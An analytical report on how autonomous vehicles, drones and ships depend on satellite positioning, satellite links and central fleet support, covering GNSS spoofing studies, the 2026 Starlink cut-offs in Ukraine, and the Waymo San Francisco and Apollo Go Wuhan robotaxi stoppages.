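Until 2020, researchers generally assumed that fusion would protect self-driving cars from spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on positioning software from Baidu Apollo, a Chinese system that was already running robotaxi services. The software combined data from a high-end GPS receiver, lidar and inertial sensors, and was accurate to about 5 centimetres. They fed it sensor data recorded on real drives, with the GPS positions altered.

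Fusion gave considerable protection. Even when the researchers looked for the most harmful false input at each moment, the estimated position moved by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of cases. It takes more than 90 centimetres to put a car off the road, and 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane.

A few results exceeded 2 metres, and in all of them the error grew exponentially. They occurred when sensor noise and software imperfections had made the filter's uncertainty unusually large. The false GPS position then pulled the estimate so far from the truth that the correct laser position looked like the outlier. The filter's outlier test, which normally protects the car, began to reject the laser position that could have corrected the error.

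Shen and colleagues designed an attack around such moments that succeeded in more than 90% of trials on each of six recorded drives. This shows that fusion doesn't guarantee protection, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen on a road. The researchers assumed that an attacker could control the position the receiver calculated and track the car's true position precisely. They also tested mainly one design, published in 2018, so their success rate can't be applied to the robotaxis of 2026. In that design, only the positioning software could detect that the car was leaving its lane. A camera that tracked the lane markings independently would have provided another check.

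In a later review, *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) were more doubtful about how well attacks work in practice. They examined 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and found that satellite spoofing can often control a position only to within metres, because of noise in the environment and limited knowledge of the target's equipment. Steering a car off the road this way is difficult because the difference between staying on the road and leaving it can be less than a metre, but sending it down the wrong street needs much less precision.

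The false signal also has to be continuous, because filters are good at smoothing out brief errors. Attacks on other sensors are also limited. Interfering with a lidar or an inertial sensor, for example, depends heavily on distance and careful aim.

The review's most important finding is that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore apply to one component rather than a complete car. This is a reason to doubt the more alarming demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the other 55 attacks would fail. Zhang and colleagues warn that fusion has not been certified as a defence. Their review also leaves out newer cars in which a single AI model handles everything from camera images to steering.

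A car uses its own position to work out where everything else is, so even a small position error can affect more than steering. When the reviewers added an error of less than a metre in a simulation with recorded traffic data, the software in one case wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. A real car might brake for no reason while still in its lane.

### Detecting a false position

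Since checks inside the receiver can miss a consistent set of false signals, detectors on vehicles compare the satellite position with evidence that those signals do not affect. The simplest comparison is:

disagreement = change in satellite position − movement measured on board

If the satellite position advances 21 metres in one second while the wheels measure 20, the difference could be random error. But if the gap grows by a metre every second, it reaches 10 metres after ten seconds, while random errors in the individual readings largely cancel out.

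In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained a neural network to track this disagreement, how fast it changes, and whether that change is speeding up. They used AV-GPS, a public collection of recordings from real driving with and without spoofing. The largest part contains 62,042 observations, about a quarter of them spoofed. On drives from this part that were not used in training, the network missed 4.3% of spoofed cases and raised false alarms in 0.9% of normal ones. In a separate recording, it detected two attacks within four measurements of their start.

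At a new location, where trees partly blocked the sky, the network caught nearly all the spoofing, but its false alarm rate rose to 12.6%. Two networks with more conventional designs had false alarm rates of about 9% there, so the more elaborate design did not help with the harder problem.

If a car ran the check once a second, a false alarm rate of 0.9% would mean about 30 false alarms an hour, and 12.6% would mean about 450. Many would probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but the car still couldn't pull over for each one. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) partly addresses this with a second detector, which raises an alarm only when the evidence stays strong for several measurements in a row. This reduces false alarms but delays real ones. On the largest part of AV-GPS,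 the second detector would rank a random spoofed moment as more suspicious than a random normal one 99.3% of the time. Both detectors assume that nobody has tampered with the motion sensors.

Cameras can also help detect spoofing. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned AI models that process both images and text to recognise whether a car was turning left or right, going straight or standing still. The models used four seconds of video and changes in speed, acceleration and rotation. If the satellite track showed a left turn while the camera and sensors showed a right turn, the system reported spoofing.

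The researchers trained the models on drives in Tokyo and tested them in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where people drive on the other side of the road. The models scored 94–95% for recognising manoeuvres on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and wrong identifications. They detected all 10 false turns and all 20 clips in which the satellite track moved while the car stood still. They detected 88–93% of the 60 clips in which the satellite position froze while the car kept moving.

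The test was so small that a detector that catches only 74% of false turns would still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The 94–95% score measures how well the models recognise driving, not how rarely they raise false alarms about spoofing. Aldeen and colleagues simulated the spoofing by changing recorded coordinates, without transmitting false signals to a receiver. They ran the models on a server with a powerful graphics processor, where each check took about half a second. They acknowledge that the method can miss a slow drift that leaves the car apparently driving straight ahead, because it looks for a wrong manoeuvre.

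Slow drift is hard to detect from motion alone, because wheel and inertial sensors drift too. A second source of absolute position helps. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, compared satellite positions with rough positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and used motion sensors to fill the gaps between them. They tested the method in simulated driving and on several Android phones under real attacks at Jammertest 2024, an organised trial in Norway. At a low false alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with. But it needs those networks to be available and the positions they provide to be trustworthy, so it replaces part of the dependence on satellites with dependence on another service.

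A vehicle's options after an alarm matter as much as the alarm itself. A robotaxi whose laser scans match its map well can do without satellites for a while, so a false alarm has almost no effect on it. A drone with no other source of position has to land or hand control to a pilot, so frequent false alarms would make it useless.

### Which vehicles depend on satellites most

| Vehicle | Other sources of position | If the signal is lost | If the signal is false |
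|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Detailed map matched to lidar or cameras; wheel and inertial sensors | Can usually continue on mapped streets | Little effect while the map match is good |
| Consumer car | The driver; cameras that follow lane lines | Navigation becomes unreliable, but the car remains drivable | Wrong directions |
| Delivery drone | Inertial sensors; sometimes a downward camera | Drifts with the wind, lands or needs a pilot | Leaves its route while its reported position looks normal |
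| Survey drone | The same, plus markers on the ground | Stops the survey or records less accurate positions | Produces a map in the wrong place |
| Farm tractor | Usually a driver; wheel and inertial sensors | Automatic steering stops | Crooked or shifted rows |
| Mine truck | Wheel and inertial sensors; radar or lidar for obstacles | Driverless trucks stop, and dispatchers lose track of vehicles | May leave its lane or appear in the wrong place |
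| Ship | The crew, radar, compass, depth soundings | Alarms sound, and the crew navigate by other means | May go off course before anybody notices |

Robotaxis probably depend least on satellites for steering. Waymo said in 2016 that its cars did not have to rely on GPS. It now says, a little more cautiously, that they use maps and live sensor data "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS". Waymo does not say in either statement how long a car can drive without a signal, or whether it can start a trip without one. Robotaxis may also need satellite positioning for other tasks, such as meeting a passenger.

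A consumer car can be safer to operate without satellites, even with far less equipment, because a person is driving. The main risk is false directions. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of attacks on phones, describes an experiment in which researchers fed false positions to a phone that was giving a driver directions. The driver can still see a closed road or a wrong street name, but may not recognise a wrong turn in an unfamiliar city.

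Delivery drones are among the vehicles most exposed to lost or false satellite signals. Zhang and colleagues note that drones use inertial sensors for rapid stabilisation, with some controllers running 400 times a second, so a drone that loses the satellites can stay level and does not fall. But without position corrections, it can drift as far as 300 metres in a minute in a wind of 5 metres per second. If a false signal shifts a hovering drone's satellite position 50 metres to the east, the autopilot will fly it 50 metres to the west to compensate.

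Survey drones fly much like delivery drones, but they often use satellite corrections to place each photograph to within a few centimetres. If the corrections stop, the drone may still fly safely but produce data too inaccurate to use. Surveyors can catch a false position by placing markers at known points on the ground and checking that they appear in the right place on the finished map.

Tractors need similar accuracy, and an open field has few features for a laser or camera to match. Farmers can steer by hand, but many stopped planting when they lost that accuracy during the solar storm of May 2024. A false position that shifts slowly might be worse, because the farmer would see no reason to stop.

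Mines have plenty of features to match against a stored map, but digging keeps changing them, so the map soon goes out of date. High pit walls can also block satellite signals. Large mines use GPS for dispatch, fleet management and driverless haulage, according to the editor's introduction to an opinion article by Neil Cawse in the trade outlet Mining Technology. When GPS fails, trucks disappear from live maps, drilling becomes less accurate and safety systems can malfunction. Driverless trucks should stop when they lose their position, so interference across a whole site may halt them all at once.

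A ship's crew have more time and more alternatives than a drone operator, but the *Pole Star* trial showed how much of a ship's equipment can fail at once when GPS is jammed. In the Persian Gulf, interference disrupted more than 10,000 vessels in the first months of 2026, according to Cawse, who runs a vehicle-tracking company. Some ships' systems showed them at airports or nuclear power plants. A crew will immediately reject a position like that, but may accept one that is a few hundred metres off until they check it against the radar or the coast. A robot boat needs software to do this check.

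Cost helps explain why the vehicles that most need a backup to satellite navigation often lack one. A 2026 study for the European Space Agency concluded that automated and assisted driving needs better "availability, robustness, and verification", not just more accuracy, according to RNTF's *ESA study* (2026). The largest gap was economic, in that the technology has to spread beyond pilot projects. RNTF argues that size, weight, power use and price are an even bigger obstacle for drones. A satellite navigation chip can cost as little as $3, and a heavy backup shortens a drone's flight.

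## Radio and satellite links to vehicles

A vehicle with an accurate position fix may still need a data link to its operator. How much it needs the link depends on what data the link carries and how long the vehicle can wait for that data.

Steering commands need little capacity, perhaps a few kilobits a second, but must arrive within a fraction of a second. Live video needs about a thousand times more capacity. Corrections to satellite positioning are small, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. A change of mission, such as a new destination, is a short message that the operator may send once a day or never.

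The pilot of a remotely controlled drone needs continuous video and control. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, about 35,800 kilometres up, and a signal takes 0.24 seconds to reach it and come down again. Sending video to the pilot and a command back to the drone therefore takes 0.48 seconds, during which a drone flying at 160 km/h covers 21 metres. The satellites of SpaceX's Starlink internet service orbit at roughly 550 kilometres, which cuts the travel time to less than a hundredth of a second, although processing on the ground adds to it.

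An autonomous vehicle may use the link only for occasional questions and new instructions, so it can often wait. Suppose a link fails λ times an hour on average, and outages last d hours on average, with short ones much more common than long ones. On a trip of T hours, a vehicle that can wait w hours has this chance of an interruption:

P = 1 − e^(−λ × T × e^(−w/d))

If a link fails once every 100 hours, for ten minutes on average, a drone that cannot wait at all has a 9.5% chance of an interruption on a ten-hour trip, while a vehicle that can wait half an hour has a 0.5% chance. Being able to wait that long helps as much as making the link fail one-twentieth as often. But the formula assumes that long outages are extremely rare, and in practice they have been more common than that.

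### Drone boats adrift off California

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off the California coast. Operators lost contact with the boats, and the test stopped for almost an hour. This account comes from the Reuters article *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), which cites internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

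Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so it can lose many of them and keep working. This protects it against an enemy who shoots down satellites one at a time, but not against a common-cause failure of the whole network. Having two dozen boats didn't protect against such a failure either, because they all used the same network.

In an earlier series of Navy tests, in April 2025, Starlink struggled with the amount of data when operators controlled several boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report noted that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A test with one boat would not reveal this kind of problem, because it appears only when the vehicles together send more data than the connection can carry. If a shared connection can carry 40 megabits a second and each vehicle sends 5 megabits a second of video, it can support eight vehicles. A ninth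 can degrade the video from all nine, and delay the steering commands too unless the network gives them priority.

The same report faulted radios made by Silvus and a network system from Viasat, so replacing Starlink would not have solved every problem. Starlink connections also dropped intermittently in other Navy tests in the weeks before the August outage, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

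Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Jeans that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. That view is reasonable for a cheap service that works almost anywhere, but it is easier to accept when boats can carry on by themselves for an hour. These boats apparently could not do that.

### The February 2026 cut-off in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provided something close to an experiment, because both armies had come to rely on Starlink and SpaceX cut off only Russia's access. Russia had bought terminals through third countries, and by late 2025 it was mounting them on drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how the Russian unit Rubikon used video from such drones to attack moving vehicles on a Ukrainian supply road.

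On 27 January 2026, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within days, SpaceX made terminals in Ukraine disconnect when they moved faster than about 75–90 km/h. It then worked with the Ukrainian government on a list of approved terminals and cut off the rest on 5 February.

| Measure | Before | After | Who produced it |
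|---|---|---|---|
| Ground engagements per day | 338 on 1 February | No more than 200 on 2–8 February | Ukraine's General Staff |
| Land retaken by Ukraine | No comparable gain since summer 2023 | 49 to over 200 km² in less than a week | Estimates, the higher one based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank |
| Effectiveness of Russian drone attacks near the front | January level | 20–40% lower in February | A Ukrainian commander |
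| Rubikon's videos of strikes far behind the front | Regular since late 2025 | None since the start of February | The Russian outlet The Insider, from Rubikon's channels |
| Long-range drones launched by Russia per night | 143 in January | 181 in February | The data analyst Marcus Welsch |

The fall in ground engagements is weak evidence. The Insider's *No connection*, which reports the figures, also gives an average of about 180 Russian attacks a day for January and February. Compared with that average, 1 February was unusual and the week after it was fairly normal.

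Ukraine did gain territory, but it had also moved large forces to that part of the front. NATO officials linked the gains directly to the Starlink cut-off, while The Insider thought several causes might have combined. Russian troops kept advancing elsewhere. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Polish think tank OSW, reports that they captured more villages near Sloviansk and the town of Shakhove around the same time.

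The evidence on drones is more convincing because the effect appeared where one would expect it. Rubikon's videos stopped, and Ukrainian soldiers noticed that a type of drone that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. A unit can stop publishing videos without stopping its attacks, but here soldiers on the opposing side also noticed a change. Long-range drones are a useful comparison because most follow a route programmed before launch. Russia launched 27% more of them per night in February than in January, according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*.

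Accounts of the effect on Russian command are harder to weigh. A Russian deputy defence minister said the cut-off had not affected the drone forces' intensity or effectiveness, while Ukrainian officials called it a catastrophe for Russia. Both had obvious reasons to exaggerate. Russian pro-war bloggers had less reason to invent a Russian setback, and one wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to the level of 2022.

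Some Ukrainian soldiers also lost service because they had not yet registered their terminals, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. At first, the authorities updated the list of registered terminals only once a day.

### How fast Russia found substitutes

The first substitutes arrived within four days. OSW reports that by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, and that drone units were using mesh radio more, in which each device relays the others' signals. Soldiers also went back to field telephones, laid fibre-optic cable and used cheap Chinese radios, which need repeaters beyond 10–15 kilometres.

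These replaced only part of what Starlink had done. Yamal's satellites are geostationary, so the signal is delayed. According to a review from the front, wind knocked the large dish out of line and the connection was only fast enough to send a message. The dishes also helped Ukrainian troops locate command posts.

Estimates of the recovery time range from weeks to years, largely because they refer to different things. Ukrainian estimates quoted by The Insider gave Russia up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. The commander cited by Welsch expected replacements within one to two months but nothing equally efficient for three to five years. Rassvet, Russia's answer to Starlink, had only six satellites in orbit when Welsch wrote. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that it had more than 30 by the end of October.

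Text messages can have a quick substitute even when live video from a fast drone has none. An operator who checks only whether "communications" have a backup would miss this difference.

### When the provider changes the rules

Ukraine lost part of the same service eight months later. Its drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, under a contract that Germany reportedly funds until April 2027. On 14 October 2026, their links began to drop above certain speeds. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications specialist, said the armed forces had received no warning and some missions had failed, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

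Reports differ on the speed limits. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the vehicle, with the limit rising to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza puts the limit at 160 km/h on the first day and 60–80 km/h on the second, before it rose again.

President Trump said on 22 October that the service was running without restrictions, but a senior European official told the Associated Press that the speed limit remained, according to Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place in Ukraine* (2026). The limit lasted ten days in all. It was back by 12 November, according to Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026).

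Nobody took responsibility for the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine. According to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. Another senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk said that the US military and the president decide any limits on Starshield. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that SpaceX denied in November that any restrictions were in place and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe this explanation.

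The consequences are also disputed. Ukraine uses small, fast interceptor drones to ram Russian attack drones, and Zelensky said the interceptors lost their connection above 100 miles per hour. He blamed this limit for successful attacks on electrical substations. But Russia was also on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August, so more drones would probably have got through even without the limit. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and hurt civilians more. Cook (2026) reports these accounts in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*.

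In February, SpaceX used the same control at Ukraine's request to stop Russian drones from using the network. A network that could not disconnect anyone would have gone on serving both armies. The problem in October was that Ukraine had no say in how SpaceX or the US government used that control, and could not establish who had used it.

Averre points out that an army owns a tank once it has bought it, but relies on a provider to keep supplying a satellite link. The usual availability figures are a poor guide to the risk that a government will restrict the link, because they treat failures as random. A government restricts a service when it has a reason to, which may well be during a crisis.

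A political decision can also affect several services at once. In the same week, Zelensky said that Ukraine's partners had given it no warning of Russian ballistic missile attacks on two consecutive nights, while Trump said that the US was still sharing intelligence. Whatever the explanation, Ukraine depended on one government for both its drone links and its missile warnings, so two technically unrelated networks could fail together.

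### Drones that need no radio

Both armies have made their combat drones less dependent on radio links in several ways, each with its own drawback. The simplest, used by both since 2024, is to have the drone unwind a thin optical fibre behind it. The fibre carries video and commands as light, so radio jamming does not affect it, and the drone emits no radio signal for a detector to pick up.

The main drawback of a fibre-optic link is its weight. A standard coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so twenty kilometres weigh about 1.4 kilograms without the spool. A small drone has to give up battery or cargo to carry that. The fibre can also snag or break, and the operator normally has to buy a new length for every flight.

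Onboard guidance removes the need for a link during the last part of the flight. The operator selects an object in the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal fails. This hardly affects range, but it requires a small computer that costs from tens to a few hundred dollars, on a drone that may cost only a few hundred itself. The software can lose its target in smoke or confuse it with something similar, and without a link nobody can correct the mistake or call off the attack.

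A drone with a fixed destination can fly nearly the whole way without a link. A specialist at a Ukrainian charity told Militarnyi that the October limits did not affect strikes on Russian refineries, because Ukraine already could not use Starlink over Russian territory. Ukraine resumed those strikes on 15 October, a day after the limits began.

But operating without a link still has drawbacks. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, writes that SpaceX's restrictions over Russia hampered Ukrainian strikes there. He also cites a report that Ukraine has adopted an Israeli satellite system, which may allow last-minute changes of target.

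Jamming is becoming a less reliable defence against drones. It can still stop a drone that needs a continuous radio link, but it doesn't affect one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and it may come too late against one with onboard guidance. Satellite links are harder to jam than ordinary radio links because the terminal's antenna points at the sky, away from most jammers on the ground. Defences that rely on detecting radio signals may also miss a drone controlled by cable.

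Radar, cameras and microphones can detect drones that send no radio signals, and nets, guns and interceptors can stop them. Welsch reports that interceptor drones accounted for about a third of Ukraine's successful interceptions of long-range drones in early 2026. Then in October the interceptors turned out to depend on a satellite link, so a defence that replaces jamming with interceptors can end up with a new single point of failure.

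### A week without satellite communications

Ships depend on satellite links more than most civilian users do. *The economic impact of a loss of satcom*, by the consultancy London Economics (2025), estimates what a seven-day loss of all communications satellites would cost Canada and the 23 member states of the European Space Agency. The central estimate is €10.2 billion, and the high estimate is about €20 billion. Shipping accounts for €9.58 billion, or 94%, of the central estimate.

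The study covered shipping, aviation, consumers, energy and payments. The researchers consulted 48 users, operators and experts, identified the fallback for each use, and compared an average week with and without the satellites. They counted lost economic activity, delays, carbon emissions and the value consumers place on being connected. They left out defence, government, media and road vehicles, so the estimate does not directly apply to robotaxis or military drones.

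The figure for shipping is high partly because of a safety rule. Passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages must carry working equipment for the global distress system, which relies mainly on satellites on the high seas. In an outage, a ship already at sea could continue to the nearest port. A ship in port, even if seaworthy, could not legally leave unless the country where it is registered granted an exemption, and its insurer might then dispute any claim.

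Accidents account for about €114 million, or just over 1% of the maritime loss. Nearly all the rest comes from disrupted trade and its effects on other businesses. London Economics based the accident figure on the 788 distress alerts that Inmarsat, a satellite operator, handled in 2023, or about 15 a week. It assumed that half of these involve ships in critical condition and that a fifth of those ships are European or Canadian. Some would be close enough to shore to call for help by ordinary radio, which leaves one ship in distress far out at sea. The consultancy assumed that this ship and its cargo would lose 30% of their €352 million value and that two of the crew would die, with each life valued at €4.1 million.

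The total therefore depends heavily on how long ships would stay in port. It would probably be much smaller if governments granted exemptions within hours and insurers accepted them. But the study assumes an average week, and a week with a major storm would be worse. The scenario is deliberately extreme, and London Economics calls it improbable and most likely impossible, because anything that disabled every communications satellite would probably disrupt navigation satellites too. ESA commissioned the study to inform ministers about the value of satellite communications, so the agency had an interest in a large estimate.

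The most useful finding for other operators may be that requiring backup equipment does not by itself keep the backup working. Ships still have to carry long-range high-frequency radio, but many of the shore stations that used to monitor distress calls have closed, and crews are out of practice because satellite equipment is easier to use.

### Backup links

A second satellite provider is a real backup only if it has its own satellites, ground stations and control software. After October 2026, Ukraine would say that the two providers also need to be under separate governments. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes armed forces as scrambling for alternatives. Few alternatives are ready, as the examples in Averre show.

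| Alternative | Status in October 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OneWeb (French-British) | More than 600 satellites in service | Terminals cost up to $10,000; a portable military one weighs about 9 kg |
| IRIS² (EU) | First launches expected in 2029 | Years from service; 348 satellites planned |
| ICEYE and Nokia (Finland) | Agreement with Ukraine to explore a network | First satellites of their wider programme expected in 2028 |
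| OBRIA (Ukraine and Denmark) | One test satellite in orbit | Far too small to replace Starlink |

A 9-kilogram terminal is fine for a boat or a command post but too heavy for a small drone. Switching from Starlink to OneWeb is also slow. A satellite consultant explains in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) that Starlink terminals cannot connect to OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them. A backup therefore has to be on the vehicle before the first link fails, which adds cost, weight and testing.

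Even the alternatives depend partly on SpaceX for launches. The Ukrainian test satellite reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb was preparing to launch 32 replacement satellites on another. This dependency is much less urgent, because satellites already in orbit don't need a rocket, but it would matter if OneWeb had to replace many satellites quickly or Ukraine wanted to expand its network.

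Local radio doesn't need satellites, but the horizon limits its range, as it limits a jammer's. Two boats with antennas 3 metres above the water can communicate up to about 12 kilometres apart. A relay drone at 100 metres can reach each boat from about 42 kilometres away, so it could connect boats up to 84 kilometres apart. Hills and waves shorten these distances. A nearby jammer can also block the signal, and the relay adds another part that can fail. Vehicles in a fleet that works close together can still use local radio to share positions and avoid each other while the satellite link is down.

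The most robust defence against a lost link is a mission that can finish without one. A survey boat can carry its whole route on board, store its measurements and send them later. A delivery drone can complete a flight if it has a safe place to land and can avoid other aircraft without help. Before departure, the operator decides which tasks may continue without a link, for how long and within what area, and what the vehicle does when that permission runs out. During the August 2025 outage, even an hour's permission to continue along a planned route might have kept the Navy's test going.

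That freedom is risky because an operator cannot recall a vehicle that has lost its link. A survey boat that continues on its route may meet a fishing fleet that arrived after it set out, so it needs sensors that let it avoid other boats. A weapon may continue towards a target after civilians have arrived. The more harm a vehicle could do, the sooner it should stop when the link fails. Operators can check the chosen limits by switching the link off during trials, preferably with all their vehicles running and without warning the crew.

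## Central fleet software and remote staff

A robotaxi fleet can stop all at once even if every car has a working data link and can determine its position. The cars run the same driving software, get their trips and road closures from the same central servers, and rely on the same support staff when the software can't decide what to do. Human taxi drivers also face the same weather and traffic as each other, but each decides how to cross a junction where the lights have failed. Some will be too cautious and others too bold, but they won't all be held up waiting for the same support staff to respond.

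In a hypothetical city with 1,000 robotaxis, each car gets stuck in traffic on an average of one day in a thousand. If the cars fail independently, about one gets stuck each day, and ten or more get stuck on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If a shared cause stops the whole fleet, all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 1,000 days, or almost three years. A company that reports only stoppages per car would publish the same figure in both cases.

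When a fleet shares software, both flaws and repairs reach every vehicle. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. The remedy was a software update, which is much faster than retraining thousands of drivers. But restrictions also apply to the whole fleet. After California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways earlier that month, the company suspended freeway driving nationwide.

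### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco stoppage began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark along major roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, though it is unclear how many were driving at the time.

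The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This mostly worked, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had caused no great trouble in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions or in traffic lanes until staff answered.

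The waiting cars then added to the congestion that had helped to trap them. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some robotaxis were blocking others. Even after remote staff answer a blocked car's request, it cannot move until the car in front does.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Some accounts describe these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet had only about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once. There was about one long stoppage for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings, so cars that usually get across can still block a city when enough traffic lights are out.

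The delays affected emergency services. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge in requests for remote assistance also slowed the hotline, which was meant for such situations.

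Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

At first, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone links between the cars and the staff. Waymo's later explanation is more convincing as the main one, because the company could still direct its fleet to park. Some cars may also have lost their links. Smith also suggests that staff may have given advice that the cars' software rejected.

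Waymo can now tell its fleet that a region has lost power, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking remote staff. It also says it has trained more hotline dispatchers and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. But at the March hearing it would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car or when it would add capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had already refused to give the state regulator the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

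Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. A suspension would have stopped new trips, but cars already on the road would still have needed a way to reach a parking place. Without the timeline, outsiders can't tell how many of the stoppages an earlier suspension would have prevented.

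### Why the queue grows so quickly

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet has 800 cars, and each asks one question every two hours, which takes a member of staff one minute to answer. The average number of busy staff is:

staff busy = cars × minutes per answer / minutes between questions

This gives 800 × 1 / 120, or about 7. If the traffic lights fail and each car sends a question every ten minutes instead, the result is 800 × 1 / 10, or 80.

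Suppose the operator has 20 people on duty, three times as many as it needs on a normal day. They can answer 20 questions a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes instead of once every ten. It spends the other 30 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 600 cars are standing still. As long as there are fewer than 80 staff, the number of waiting cars is roughly:

cars waiting = 800 − 10 × staff

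One more person on duty therefore frees ten cars. Reducing questions works as well as hiring. If an outage message to the fleet halves the questions, 40 people can do the work of 80.

A real queue would probably be worse, because questions come in bursts and one about a blocked junction may take longer than a routine one. If the average answer takes three minutes, the fleet needs 240 people. Stopped cars also create new problems for the cars behind them. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

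In February 2026 Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that ratio, the invented fleet of 800 would have about 19. That may be enough, because not every car is on the road at once and agents who normally help cars elsewhere can help the affected city. The number of agents needed also depends on how often the cars request help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, he asked seven American companies for that figure and none would give it. Without it, nobody outside the companies can work out how large an outage their staff could handle.

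### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, probably for a different reason. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about the cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

The police statement said that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. It gave only "system failure" as a preliminary explanation, reported no injuries and said that the investigation was continuing. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped, though the number of cars driving that evening is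 not known.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, so that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. It left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Wang also mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

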